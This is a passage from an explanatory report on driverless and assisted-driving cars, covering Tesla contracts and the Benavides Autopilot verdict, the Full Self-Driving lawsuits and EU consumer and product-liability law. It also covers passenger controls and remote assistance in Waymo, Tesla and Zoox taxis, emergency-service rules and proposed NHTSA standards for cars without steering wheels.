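Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, notes that earnings and insurance details are missing. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tesla sahipleri otomobillerini robotaksiye dönüştürebilecek* adds that Tesla has not announced a full package covering entry conditions or running costs. What an owner gives up will depend mostly on the contract Tesla writes. A mild contract would let her offer the car for certain hours and make no claim on it otherwise. A stricter one could require a minimum number of hours or penalise her for withdrawing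 at short notice.

She would also lose control of dispatch, where Tesla has its own interest. Musk has said that most Cybercabs will belong to Tesla and work in its service. When a passenger asks for a ride, Tesla would choose between sending its own car and sending hers. An owner who has borrowed money for a second Model Y would want the agreement to specify how Tesla makes that choice.

Private owners also do not have priority. In September Tesla began circulating an interest form for companies that want to run fleets or provide services to them. Dow (2026), in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*, pointed out that this did not include existing owners, whom Tesla had for years encouraged to expect income from their cars. Abcarius's Model 3 cannot join at all because of its computer.

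Tesla will have to rewrite some of its existing terms before an owner's car can carry a paying passenger. The maintenance and tyre plans in the Luxe Package exclude that use, and a car used as a taxi all day wears out its tyres much sooner.

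## What courts and consumer law do with those contracts

A contract can divide risk between a carmaker and its customer, but it does not bind other people the car injures. Tesla's American agreements make the customer responsible for the driving and send disputes to arbitration. An injured pedestrian has agreed to neither term and can sue the driver, the manufacturer or both in court.

### Benavides v. Tesla

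On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system. Autopilot steered and limited the car to 45 mph on roads like this one. McGee had overridden that limit by pressing the accelerator and was going 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

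McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later testified that stopping for the sign was his job and not the car's. If he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

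If the driver's responsibility excluded everyone else's, the case would have ended there. Tesla asked for judgment without a trial, and in June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused on the main claims. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which also sets out the evidence against Tesla:

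- The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.
- The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, while the software let drivers use it on a county road.
- McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot.

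Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. McGee said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. Under the other, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The plaintiffs pointed to General Motors, which already confined Super Cruise to the roads it was built for. Their expert Alan Moore suggested locking drivers out for a week after three forced shutdowns.

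Tesla replied that a manufacturer does not have to make a car that prevents irresponsible driving, and that no car in 2019 could have stopped by itself in this situation. Its best argument was about causation, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Judge Bloom answered that an injury can have several legal causes, so McGee's admission did not make him the only one. She found that the experts had given enough evidence that the design made drivers complacent, and left the rest to a jury.

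Tesla's warnings did not settle the case either. Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking, but Judge Bloom thought the issue was whether people know the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought the name meant that the car drives itself, and Elon Musk had publicly called cars with the system safer than human drivers. Tesla's public statements could therefore weaken its warnings to customers. Florida law also lets injured bystanders sue over a manufacturer's failure to warn someone else.

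On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's analysis, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

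Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief in July asking the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

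The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues in a press release that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury found the driver primarily responsible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The argument has some force, but punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved, while the jury's percentages measure how much each party contributed to the harm. Benavides's estate and Angulo answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence on both the marketing and the defects. By November Tesla was again arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

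McGee received two thirds of the fault, so the verdict is consistent with the claim that the driver is always responsible, but it shows that others can be responsible too. It does not make Tesla the driver, and it would not help anyone contest a speeding ticket. The verdict does not bind other courts, and it concerned Tesla's 2019 software. Tesla's current week-long suspensions are close to what Moore proposed, so someone who sues over a newer car would probably need to show a different flaw.

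Drivers who sue for their own injuries are in a much weaker position than bystanders. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Since 2023, people in Florida who are more than half to blame for their own injury recover nothing in most negligence cases, and Texas has a similar cut-off. If the woman in Austin looked at her phone and a jury put 67% of the fault on her, she would get nothing from Tesla for her broken arm, while a cyclist injured in the same crash could collect 33% of their damages from Tesla.

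### Buyers who paid for self-driving

Thomas LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in early 2017 for the two driving packages on his new Model S. He says he relied on Tesla's statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Five buyers, including LoSavio, sued separately in September 2022, and a federal court in California combined their cases.

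The contract has mostly worked against the plaintiffs. The court sent one group of them to arbitration and dismissed every warranty claim. The surviving claims, for fraud, negligence and breach of California's consumer protection statutes, rest on Tesla's public statements. A good deal of evidence supports these claims, including Musk's statement to investors in 2024 that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of Hardware 3 owners who had bought the package. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), the plaintiffs also presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a Level 3 or higher car in the state, although it had suggested that regulators were part of the reason for the wait.

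In that order, Judge Rita Lin let two groups of California customers seek damages together:

- those who paid for Full Self-Driving between October 20, 2016 and May 19, 2017, before the arbitration clause applied
- those who paid between May 19, 2017 and July 31, 2024 and had opted out of arbitration

Everyone else who had accepted the arbitration clause was outside the case. Oliver Abcarius, the owner who bought the package in August 2019, could have been part of it only if he had a California connection and had opted out in writing. California cannot simply ban such clauses, because the US Supreme Court held in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule against contracts that make consumers give up class actions.

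On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the entire class ruling. A class action for deception works best when every buyer saw the same false statement, such as a label on a packet. Because Tesla does not use traditional advertising or independent dealers, Judge Lin had inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software would have read the relevant page of Tesla's website. But the ordering process did not require buyers to open that page. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported that the appeals judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen.

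Judge Lin's inference is probably right about most buyers, but the appeals court wanted proof that covered all of them. The decision leaves open whether Tesla misled anyone, but it makes the answer less likely to matter, because few people will hire a lawyer over an $8,000 package if they have to prove their case alone. The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*). Australian owners, whose agreement lets them go to court, began a class action in 2025.

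### Regulators and the product's name

A regulator can act against a misleading name without proving what any particular customer read. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought proceedings against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In response, Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" but at first kept "Autopilot", according to electrive's *Autopilot debate* (2026). In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. This allowed Tesla to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars in the state. The proceedings changed the marketing shown to new customers but did not provide any money to existing ones.

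In 2020 a Munich court barred Tesla from using the term "Autopilot" after a complaint by a German body that polices unfair competition. Tesla appealed and reportedly won in 2022 (Loveday, 2022, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*).

The German transport ministry got further by negotiating. On October 6, 2026, it called the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. Tesla had offered in September to rename the product "Tesla Assisted Driving", the name it adopted in China in May, and has since made the change across Europe. In return, Germany supports approval of the system throughout the EU, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

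The two sides also agreed that the system may exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. The version approved in the Netherlands reportedly allows 50%, so on a street with a 50 km/h limit the maximum would fall from 75 km/h to 55. The lower speed cap will probably affect safety more than the name does. Lambert found that Tesla's new German page is otherwise a translation of the American one, including the claim that the system is seven times safer than human drivers.

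A new name still matters legally because it lowers what future buyers can reasonably expect from the software, and courts in both Florida and the EU consider those expectations when they judge a product. The new name does not change what Tesla told earlier buyers.

### European limits on contract terms

European buyers rely less on proving claims about advertising, because EU law restricts the contract itself. The 1993 Unfair Terms Directive covers standard terms that a business offers consumers without negotiation. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. If national courts have the necessary facts, they must consider whether a term is unfair even if the driver does not raise the issue.

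The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair. Several of them resemble clauses in Tesla's American and Australian agreements:

- excluding or limiting the company's liability when its act or omission kills or injures a consumer
- binding consumers to terms they had no real opportunity to read beforehand
- letting the company change the product's characteristics without a valid reason
- requiring consumers to take disputes exclusively to arbitration that legal provisions do not cover

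The list is a guide, and a court still has to judge each term in its context. A court cannot review the main subject of the contract or the price if the wording is plain. A carmaker might therefore argue that constantly changing software is the main subject of its contract. That argument would probably fail, because the EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly.

A second set of rules covers what the seller must deliver. The Sale of Goods Directive of 2019 applies to contracts from January 1, 2022 and includes "goods with digital elements", meaning goods, such as cars, that need built-in or connected software to perform their functions. Whether the driver assistance package counts as part of the car depends on the sales contract and on how the seller described the car. If there is doubt, the software is presumed to be included.

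The car must match the contract and also have the qualities that a buyer can reasonably expect. Public statements by the manufacturer, particularly in advertising, help to define those expectations. LoSavio's complaint about Tesla's website would fit this rule well, but the rule does not cover him because he bought his car before it took effect and in a country where it does not apply. A seller can avoid the duty on a particular point only if it specifically told the buyer about the shortfall and the buyer expressly and separately accepted it, so a clause in the standard terms is not enough.

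The seller must also supply the updates, including security updates, that keep the car in conformity for as long as the buyer can reasonably expect. If the software does not conform, the buyer can ask for repair and, failing that, to lower the price or end the contract. The seller is normally liable for at least two years after delivery, and some countries allow longer. If a buyer does not install an update, the seller is not liable for the resulting defects, provided it told the buyer about the update and the consequences of not installing it.

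Neither directive gives an owner a right to continual software improvements. A promise that the car would one day drive itself could count as a quality the buyer was entitled to expect. But two years is short compared with the seven years Abcarius has been waiting.

### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers people injured by a defective product, whether or not they bought it. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

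Under the new directive, software is a product. The 1985 rules let manufacturers escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they first put the product on the market. That defence suited products that stay the same after sale better than cars whose software changes every few weeks. A manufacturer can no longer use it if the defect comes from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive's recitals also treat a product as newly on the market if an update substantially modifies it. A large enough update to a car sold in 2025 could therefore arguably bring the car under the new rules.

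If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. This partly makes up for the manufacturer holding the data needed to work out what its car would have done. A court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

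Contract terms cannot exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, and a driver's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes a bystander. If a European court had reached the Key Largo jury's conclusions, Tesla would have owed Benavides's family and Angulo all of their compensation, rather than the 33% it owed in Florida, and would then have had to recover McGee's share from him. The European total would still have been far smaller, because most EU countries do not award punitive damages and their courts usually put much lower values on grief and pain.

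The directive covers death, injury, damage to other property and the destruction of private data, but not damage to the defective car or the loss to a buyer who paid for self-driving and did not get it. A driver who was looking at a phone can receive less compensation for their own injuries, or none.

### Repairing and changing the software yourself

In the United States, copyright law can stop car owners from changing the software without the manufacturer's permission. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing a digital lock on a copyrighted work, such as the code that runs a car. The Library of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. It first granted one for vehicles in 2015 and renewed it in October 2024.

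The exemption allows an owner, or a workshop acting for the owner, to bypass the lock when necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a function of the vehicle. An owner whose brake controller rejects a replacement part could therefore legally pay an independent mechanic to bypass the lock. A 2024 exemption also lets owners access the car's operational data, including diagnostic records.

The limits are considerable:

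- It does not cover programs that the owner accesses through a separate subscription service.
- It gives no protection against other laws, such as federal safety and emissions rules.
- It covers the act of bypassing a lock, and selling tools for the purpose can still be illegal.
- It does not require the manufacturer to hand over code, keys or instructions.

The subscription limit may now matter more than its drafters expected, because new American customers can get Tesla's driving software only by subscription. If courts treat software that is stored in the car but unlocked by a monthly payment as a separate subscription service, the exemption will not cover it. An owner who bought the package in 2019 would have a better argument that the exemption applies.

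Changing how a car drives is legally riskier than repairing it. Someone who disables the attention monitoring to read at the wheel remains the driver, would struggle to argue that the modification was lawful, and would weaken their claim against the manufacturer after a crash. In the EU, a business that substantially modifies a car's software outside the manufacturer's control and then puts the car back on the market can become liable as a manufacturer. Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given owners a right to much of the data their cars generate, which helps with repairs but does not allow them to rewrite the software.

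### One clause under these rules

Suppose a carmaker includes the Luxe Package clause, which lets features change or end without notice, in all its contracts in the United States and Europe. It then sends an update to a model that went on sale in 2027. After the update, the car no longer changes lanes by itself and takes bends faster. On one bend, a car crosses the centre line and injures a cyclist.

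| Person | Effect of the clause | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | None | Claim against the driver, the manufacturer or both |
| German customer who bought the car with the software included | Probably not binding, because it gives no reason for changes | Repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, if the lost function was part of the deal |
| German customer who subscribed separately | Probably not binding | Leave without charge, unless the change is minor |
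| Woman in Austin | Largely binding | Arbitration, or cancelling a subscription |

In Germany, the rule is clearer for a separate subscriber than for a buyer. Under the EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive, a company may make changes to a continuing digital service that go beyond what conformity requires only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, they cost the customer nothing extra, and the company explains them clearly. If a change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the customer has at least 30 days to leave free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the old version. The Sale of Goods Directive has no such rule, so the buyer has to argue that a car without automatic lane changes no longer conforms to the contract.

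A European court would probably uphold a better-drafted clause, such as one that allowed changes "to correct a safety defect or comply with a regulator's decision" and promised notice. The manufacturer could still use it to withdraw a feature like Tesla's rolling stop from every car, but would find it harder to justify removing automated lane changes to sell them again in a more expensive package.

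American contract law has no comparable list of suspect terms. A court can refuse to enforce a term it finds unconscionable, and sales law requires both sides to act in good faith, but these standards are vague and an arbitrator would usually apply them. The woman in Austin would have her strongest claim if the update injured her, because American sales law presumes it unconscionable to limit damages for personal injury from consumer goods. If she has only lost the lane changes and pays by the month, she can cancel her subscription.

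## Who decides in a driverless taxi

A passenger in a driverless taxi buys a single ride and takes no part in the driving. The fleet company's rules determine what the passenger may decide, and the police and the state can interrupt the trip.

### What a passenger may decide

The woman from Austin is visiting San Francisco and takes a Waymo to a restaurant. She chooses the destination, sits in the back and presses a button to start the trip. When her brother picks another restaurant, she changes the destination on the screen. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out these choices in the passenger safety plan that the company filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. She can also change the destination after arriving, or ask the car to move a short distance ahead if the kerb is unsuitable.

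A passenger in a Waymo taxi can end the ride early, but the software decides where and when the car stops. After she presses "Pull over" on the screen or in the app, the car looks for a safe place to stop, taking into account parking law, free kerb space, other road users and possible congestion. She can cancel while it looks. Support staff may then call to check on her, according to Waymo's *In-car features*.

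In its terms of service, Waymo (2023) told passengers to use the button only when they needed to get out before the destination. A passenger who dislikes how the car is driving may therefore press it to get out, but not to make the car pause and change what it is doing.

Passengers can reach a person through the support button. Waymo typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds, but a car at 30 mph travels half a mile in that time, so support is too slow to prevent a crash. Support staff can also act against the passenger's wishes. If they see what looks like a crime by a rider, they end the trip, let the car pull over somewhere safe and call 911.

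### What happens if someone touches the controls

Waymo's rider rules bar passengers from sitting in the driver's seat or touching the steering wheel, accelerator, brake pedal, gear selector, windscreen wiper controls or centre console buttons. The company may suspend or close an account without notice. Under the 2023 terms, the account holder is also responsible for guests, so if a guest grabbed the wheel, the account holder could lose the account and have to pay for the damage.

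It is less certain how the car responds when a rider touches the wheel or pedals. InsideEVs' *'Resisting The Urge'* reports that Waymo disables the manual controls during automated driving, and that a car that detects interference stops safely and alerts support. It adds that an employee may come out and drive the car if it cannot continue. Waymo's safety plan describes an automatic stop only for tampering with the external sensors. For the wheel and pedals, it says that riders are told not to touch them, and that support may end the trip after tampering and report the rider to the police. An automatic stop after a tug on the wheel is plausible, but the plan does not guarantee one.

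Tesla has similar rules for its Model Y taxis. Its *Robotaxi Rider Rules* bar passengers from sitting in the front-left seat and from trying to take control with the wheel or pedals. Tesla North's *Don't Touch the Wheel* (2026) describes a January 2026 video in which a passenger in Austin tugged the wheel. A warning appeared on the screen, and the wheel gave the passenger no control over the car. The video shows only one ride, and Tesla has probably updated the software many times since. More videos would help, but Tesla's rules let it suspend passengers who post footage of a violation.

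Tesla also runs a service with a human safety driver, which it classes as Level 2. Under the *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, passengers may sit in front, must not touch the central screen and are asked not to distract the driver. A worried passenger can ask the driver to stop, and the driver can judge the request and brake within a second or two, which no driverless service can match.

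### Cars with nothing to grab

Passengers' ability to request a stop matters more when a car has no manual controls. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a "Pull Over" button on the touchscreen and a physical STOP button between the ceiling lights. The STOP button requests a pull-over rather than an immediate stop, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support. On a highway, the car may take longer to pull over.

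In a Tesla driverless taxi, the closest thing a passenger has to a brake is the door lever. If a passenger in immediate danger pulls it fully upwards, it releases the door mechanically and the car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, the car may pull over instead. A light pull does not affect the ride. Stopping the car this way means opening a door while it is moving, and Tesla warns that improper use of the lever can cause a crash.

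Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs taxis with two facing rows of seats and no steering wheel. *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was cleared to charge for rides this summer under a limited federal exemption. Each seat has a touchscreen, and there is an emergency call button above each row, according to Zoox's rider manual (2025).

Emergency buttons must be easy to find and hard to press by accident. Evinced, an accessibility software company, described a Zoox ride by Lucy Greco, who reads Braille. The only Braille label she found inside was on the emergency button, and the light pressure of her fingers reading it started a call. The mistake was harmless because the button only made a call, but if it had braked the car hard, reading the label in traffic would have caused an emergency stop.

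### Remote assistance, step by step

A car that cannot make sense of a situation can ask a person for help. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a lorry that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Waymo gave the most detail. In its letter to Markey, a request goes like this:

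1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed.
2. The system passes the question to an available agent with the right certification.
3. The agent answers it or suggests a path. Data takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way to or from agents in the United States and 250 to or from those abroad.
4. The car keeps driving meanwhile, and usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.
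5. If an answer does arrive, the software checks it against current conditions and uses, delays or rejects it.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent proposed a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. It went ahead when the road was clear.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, and half of the agents were in the Philippines. This ratio does not show how often people help the cars. Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If a request took 30 seconds, a fully occupied agent could handle one for every 3 miles driven. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often people help.

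How often a car asks for help is a poor measure of safety by itself, because a car that asks about every doubtful traffic cone may be safer than one that never asks. It would be more useful to know how often the answer changes what the car does and how often the answer is wrong.

### When a person outside drives the car

Tesla lets its remote staff do more than the other companies do. They can connect to a car only after a request from the car or a passenger. They can advise the software, change the car's path, move it a short way forwards or backwards, or restart its systems. As a last resort, they may drive it directly. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the software grants them access, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

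The speed limit matters because the remote driver sees the road after a delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and almost 9 metres at 65 mph.

Waymo told the senator that it had never used remote driving. However, if a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can use a tool to prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. It comes close to remote driving because the agent decides when the car moves and roughly where, though the agent does not steer continuously.

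| Company | Where remote staff work | May they drive the car? | If they and the software disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | United States and Philippines | No, apart from prompting the 2 mph move to the shoulder | Software may reject the advice |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph | Software must grant access before a person can drive |
| Zoox | United States | No | Software keeps final control of the path |
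| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Software acts only if it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility (shuttles and taxis) | Michigan | No | Software must approve the advice |

### Who has the last word

The software nominally decides in a driverless taxi, but an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 shows that remote staff can influence its decisions. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

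Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. I think the doubt is narrower. The software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist itself. It has much less basis for rejecting a person's answer to a question that it sent because its confidence was low. In those cases the person effectively decides, even though the software can still formally reject the answer.

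The senator's office also asked whether the agent had an American driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one. The agent's location makes that an unlikely cause. Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced that he will introduce a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, communication delays and reporting. Rules on the first three would not clearly have prevented this mistake, but a rule that the car must stay stopped while its cameras still show an extended stop arm might have.

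Remote staff are more clearly useful after a crash. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, the car braked from 17 mph and stopped in its lane. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that a remote agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

### Police and firefighters

An officer who waves at a driverless taxi relies on its software to recognise the gesture. If the software fails to, the officer has to reach the company. Waymo's cars carry a QR code on the window that leads to a hotline for emergency services, and Waymo staff can talk to officers through the car's speakers.

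Police officers may drive a Waymo, but passengers may not. Officers need authorisation from Waymo's event response staff to switch the car to manual mode. They cannot drive a Cybercab or a Zoox in the ordinary way, because these cars have no steering controls.

Manual mode is a poor solution at a fire. In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (July 2026), Stillman reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive cars away. Morrison had told developers to fix the problems that led their cars to interfere with emergency services. NHTSA planned to meet the companies and write standards for how driverless cars behave on the road. It hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends.

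California has gone further, through Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties began in July 2026, and new regulations from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The law has two parts that matter most here:

- **Violation notices.** An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. The notice is not a fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict a permit.
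- **Emergency zones.** Emergency officials can send the company an electronic message marking an area. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

The regulations also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

Emergency zones let officials redirect every car in a fleet at once, which they could never do with human drivers. But if redirection takes two minutes, a car travelling at 25 mph can cover more than 0.8 miles in that time, so a car that is already close must still be able to recognise flares, cones and a raised hand by itself.

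### The November freeway bar

In autumn 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on California's freeways, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had already suspended them once earlier that year, after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

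The state had approved freeways as part of Waymo's operating domain, so the bar withdrew an existing permission and did not affect city driving. If the woman from Austin now wants to take a Waymo from San Francisco to Palo Alto, the car has to use slower streets, and neither she nor the software can choose the freeway.

In its defence, Waymo cites its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This record is a strong reason to keep the cars on the streets, but it does not address the state's complaint. A car can have a low crash rate overall and still be dangerous in the rare places where people are standing on the road and relying on drivers to obey them. The ban seems proportionate, provided California lifts it once Waymo shows that its cars respect closures.

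### Should passengers be able to take over?

The Austin school bus case is a good argument for an override. A passenger could have seen the stop arms, but pressing "Pull over" might not have helped, since the car could have passed the bus while looking for a place to stop. Someone riding towards a closed freeway might see the patrol cars and have no direct way to act. Passengers also risk injury from the software's mistakes, which gives them a claim to some say in what the car does.

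Passengers may also want manual control if they are trapped. If hostile people surround a driverless taxi, it will stay where it is because its software avoids hitting pedestrians. A human taxi driver could look for a gap and leave, whereas Waymo offers passengers an urgent help button and lets them sound the horn.

One argument against letting passengers take manual control is that many take taxis because they are drunk, tired, blind or have no licence. Even the experienced drivers in the Leeds simulator took more than half a minute to steer steadily after a handover, and a taxi passenger may be looking at a phone in the back seat. A frightened passenger may also grab the wheel when the car is already braking in time to avoid a crash.

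A steering override would let someone hail a taxi and drive it into a crowd, with no driver there to resist. Waymo was providing 400,000 trips a week in February. If a passenger used the wheel dangerously on one trip in 100,000, a rate invented for illustration, that would happen four times a week, or more than 200 times a year. The override would have to prevent more harm than those passengers caused, and the software's crash rate is low enough that there are relatively few crashes to prevent. Misuse would therefore have to be very rare for a steering override to be worth having.

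These objections are much weaker against a right to stop the car. A malicious passenger can do far less damage by stopping a taxi than by steering it, and German law already lets the occupants of a driverless vehicle stop it. On city streets, a firm stop within a few seconds of pressing a button would usually be safe. On a freeway, the car should pull over instead, because stopping in a lane could cause a crash. Tesla's door lever responds differently at low and high speeds in roughly this way, and a button that did the same would let the passenger stop the car without opening the door.

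A trapped passenger needs to reach, within seconds, a person who can look through the cameras, call the police and suggest a way out to the software, because stopping the car does not help. If a car breaks down in a bad place, the company could also let a sober, licensed passenger drive it a short way at low speed, with the same remote authorisation that Waymo gives to the police.

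## Cars without a steering wheel and the right to drive

Passengers who may not touch the controls of a driverless taxi can still drive their own cars. They could lose that option if carmakers built private cars without controls, as Tesla already does with the Cybercab, or if the law banned people from using the controls they have. So far only the first is happening. The second is a proposal by philosophers, though it follows fairly directly from the safety claims that driverless car companies make.

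### What American standards require

No US federal safety standard requires a steering wheel outright. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Stillman in July 2026 that the standards contain only "some indirect references to the steering wheel", which may need adjusting. News reports often get this wrong. For example, DeMattia wrote that month in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis* that federal regulations require robotaxis to have traditional controls.

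Standard 135, which has governed the brakes of cars and light trucks since 1995, does require a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

Since March 2026 NHTSA has proposed changes to six standards for automated vehicles that have no "manually operated driving controls". NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) reproduces the legal definition, which covers controls that an occupant can use for sustained, real-time steering or speed control, whether or not anyone is using them. A vehicle that has such controls must still meet every existing requirement, even if software does all the driving, so a carmaker could not use these proposals to remove the brake pedal from a car that keeps its steering wheel.

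| Standard | Proposed in 2026 | Change for vehicles without manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| 102, gear display | March | No display of the gear position |
| 103 and 104, windscreen | March | No defrosting, wiping or washing requirements |
| 110, tyre information | April | Label on the left side, as there is no driver's side |
| 135, brakes | June | No brake pedal or manual parking brake control |
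| 108, lighting | October | No manual switches for indicators, hazard lights or headlight beam; optional cyan lamps that mark the car as automated |

The brake proposal keeps the permitted stopping distances, but in cars without a brake pedal it measures them from the moment the software sends the braking command, instead of the moment a foot applies force to the pedal (Mondaq, 2026). A system on board must control the brakes, so a design that could brake only on a signal from outside the vehicle would not qualify. The warning light for a brake fault would have to be visible from every seat, since any passenger might be the one to notice it.

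Neither measurement includes the time a person or system needs to recognise that braking is necessary. At 60 mph, each second of that time adds 27 metres. NHTSA treats the software's judgement as a separate question. The agency wrote in a July ruling that there are "no performance requirements" for a system that replaces a human driver, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). It is funding a three-year project to develop some. The UN rules adopted in June go further and require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reported.

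None of the six changes is final. NHTSA extended the comment period on the brake proposal to August 26, and Morrison said at a recent workshop that engineers and lawyers were working on final rules that he hoped to publish soon, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*. NHTSA has also announced plans to change other rules, including those on mirrors, stability control, and controls and displays.

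### Exemption or self-certification

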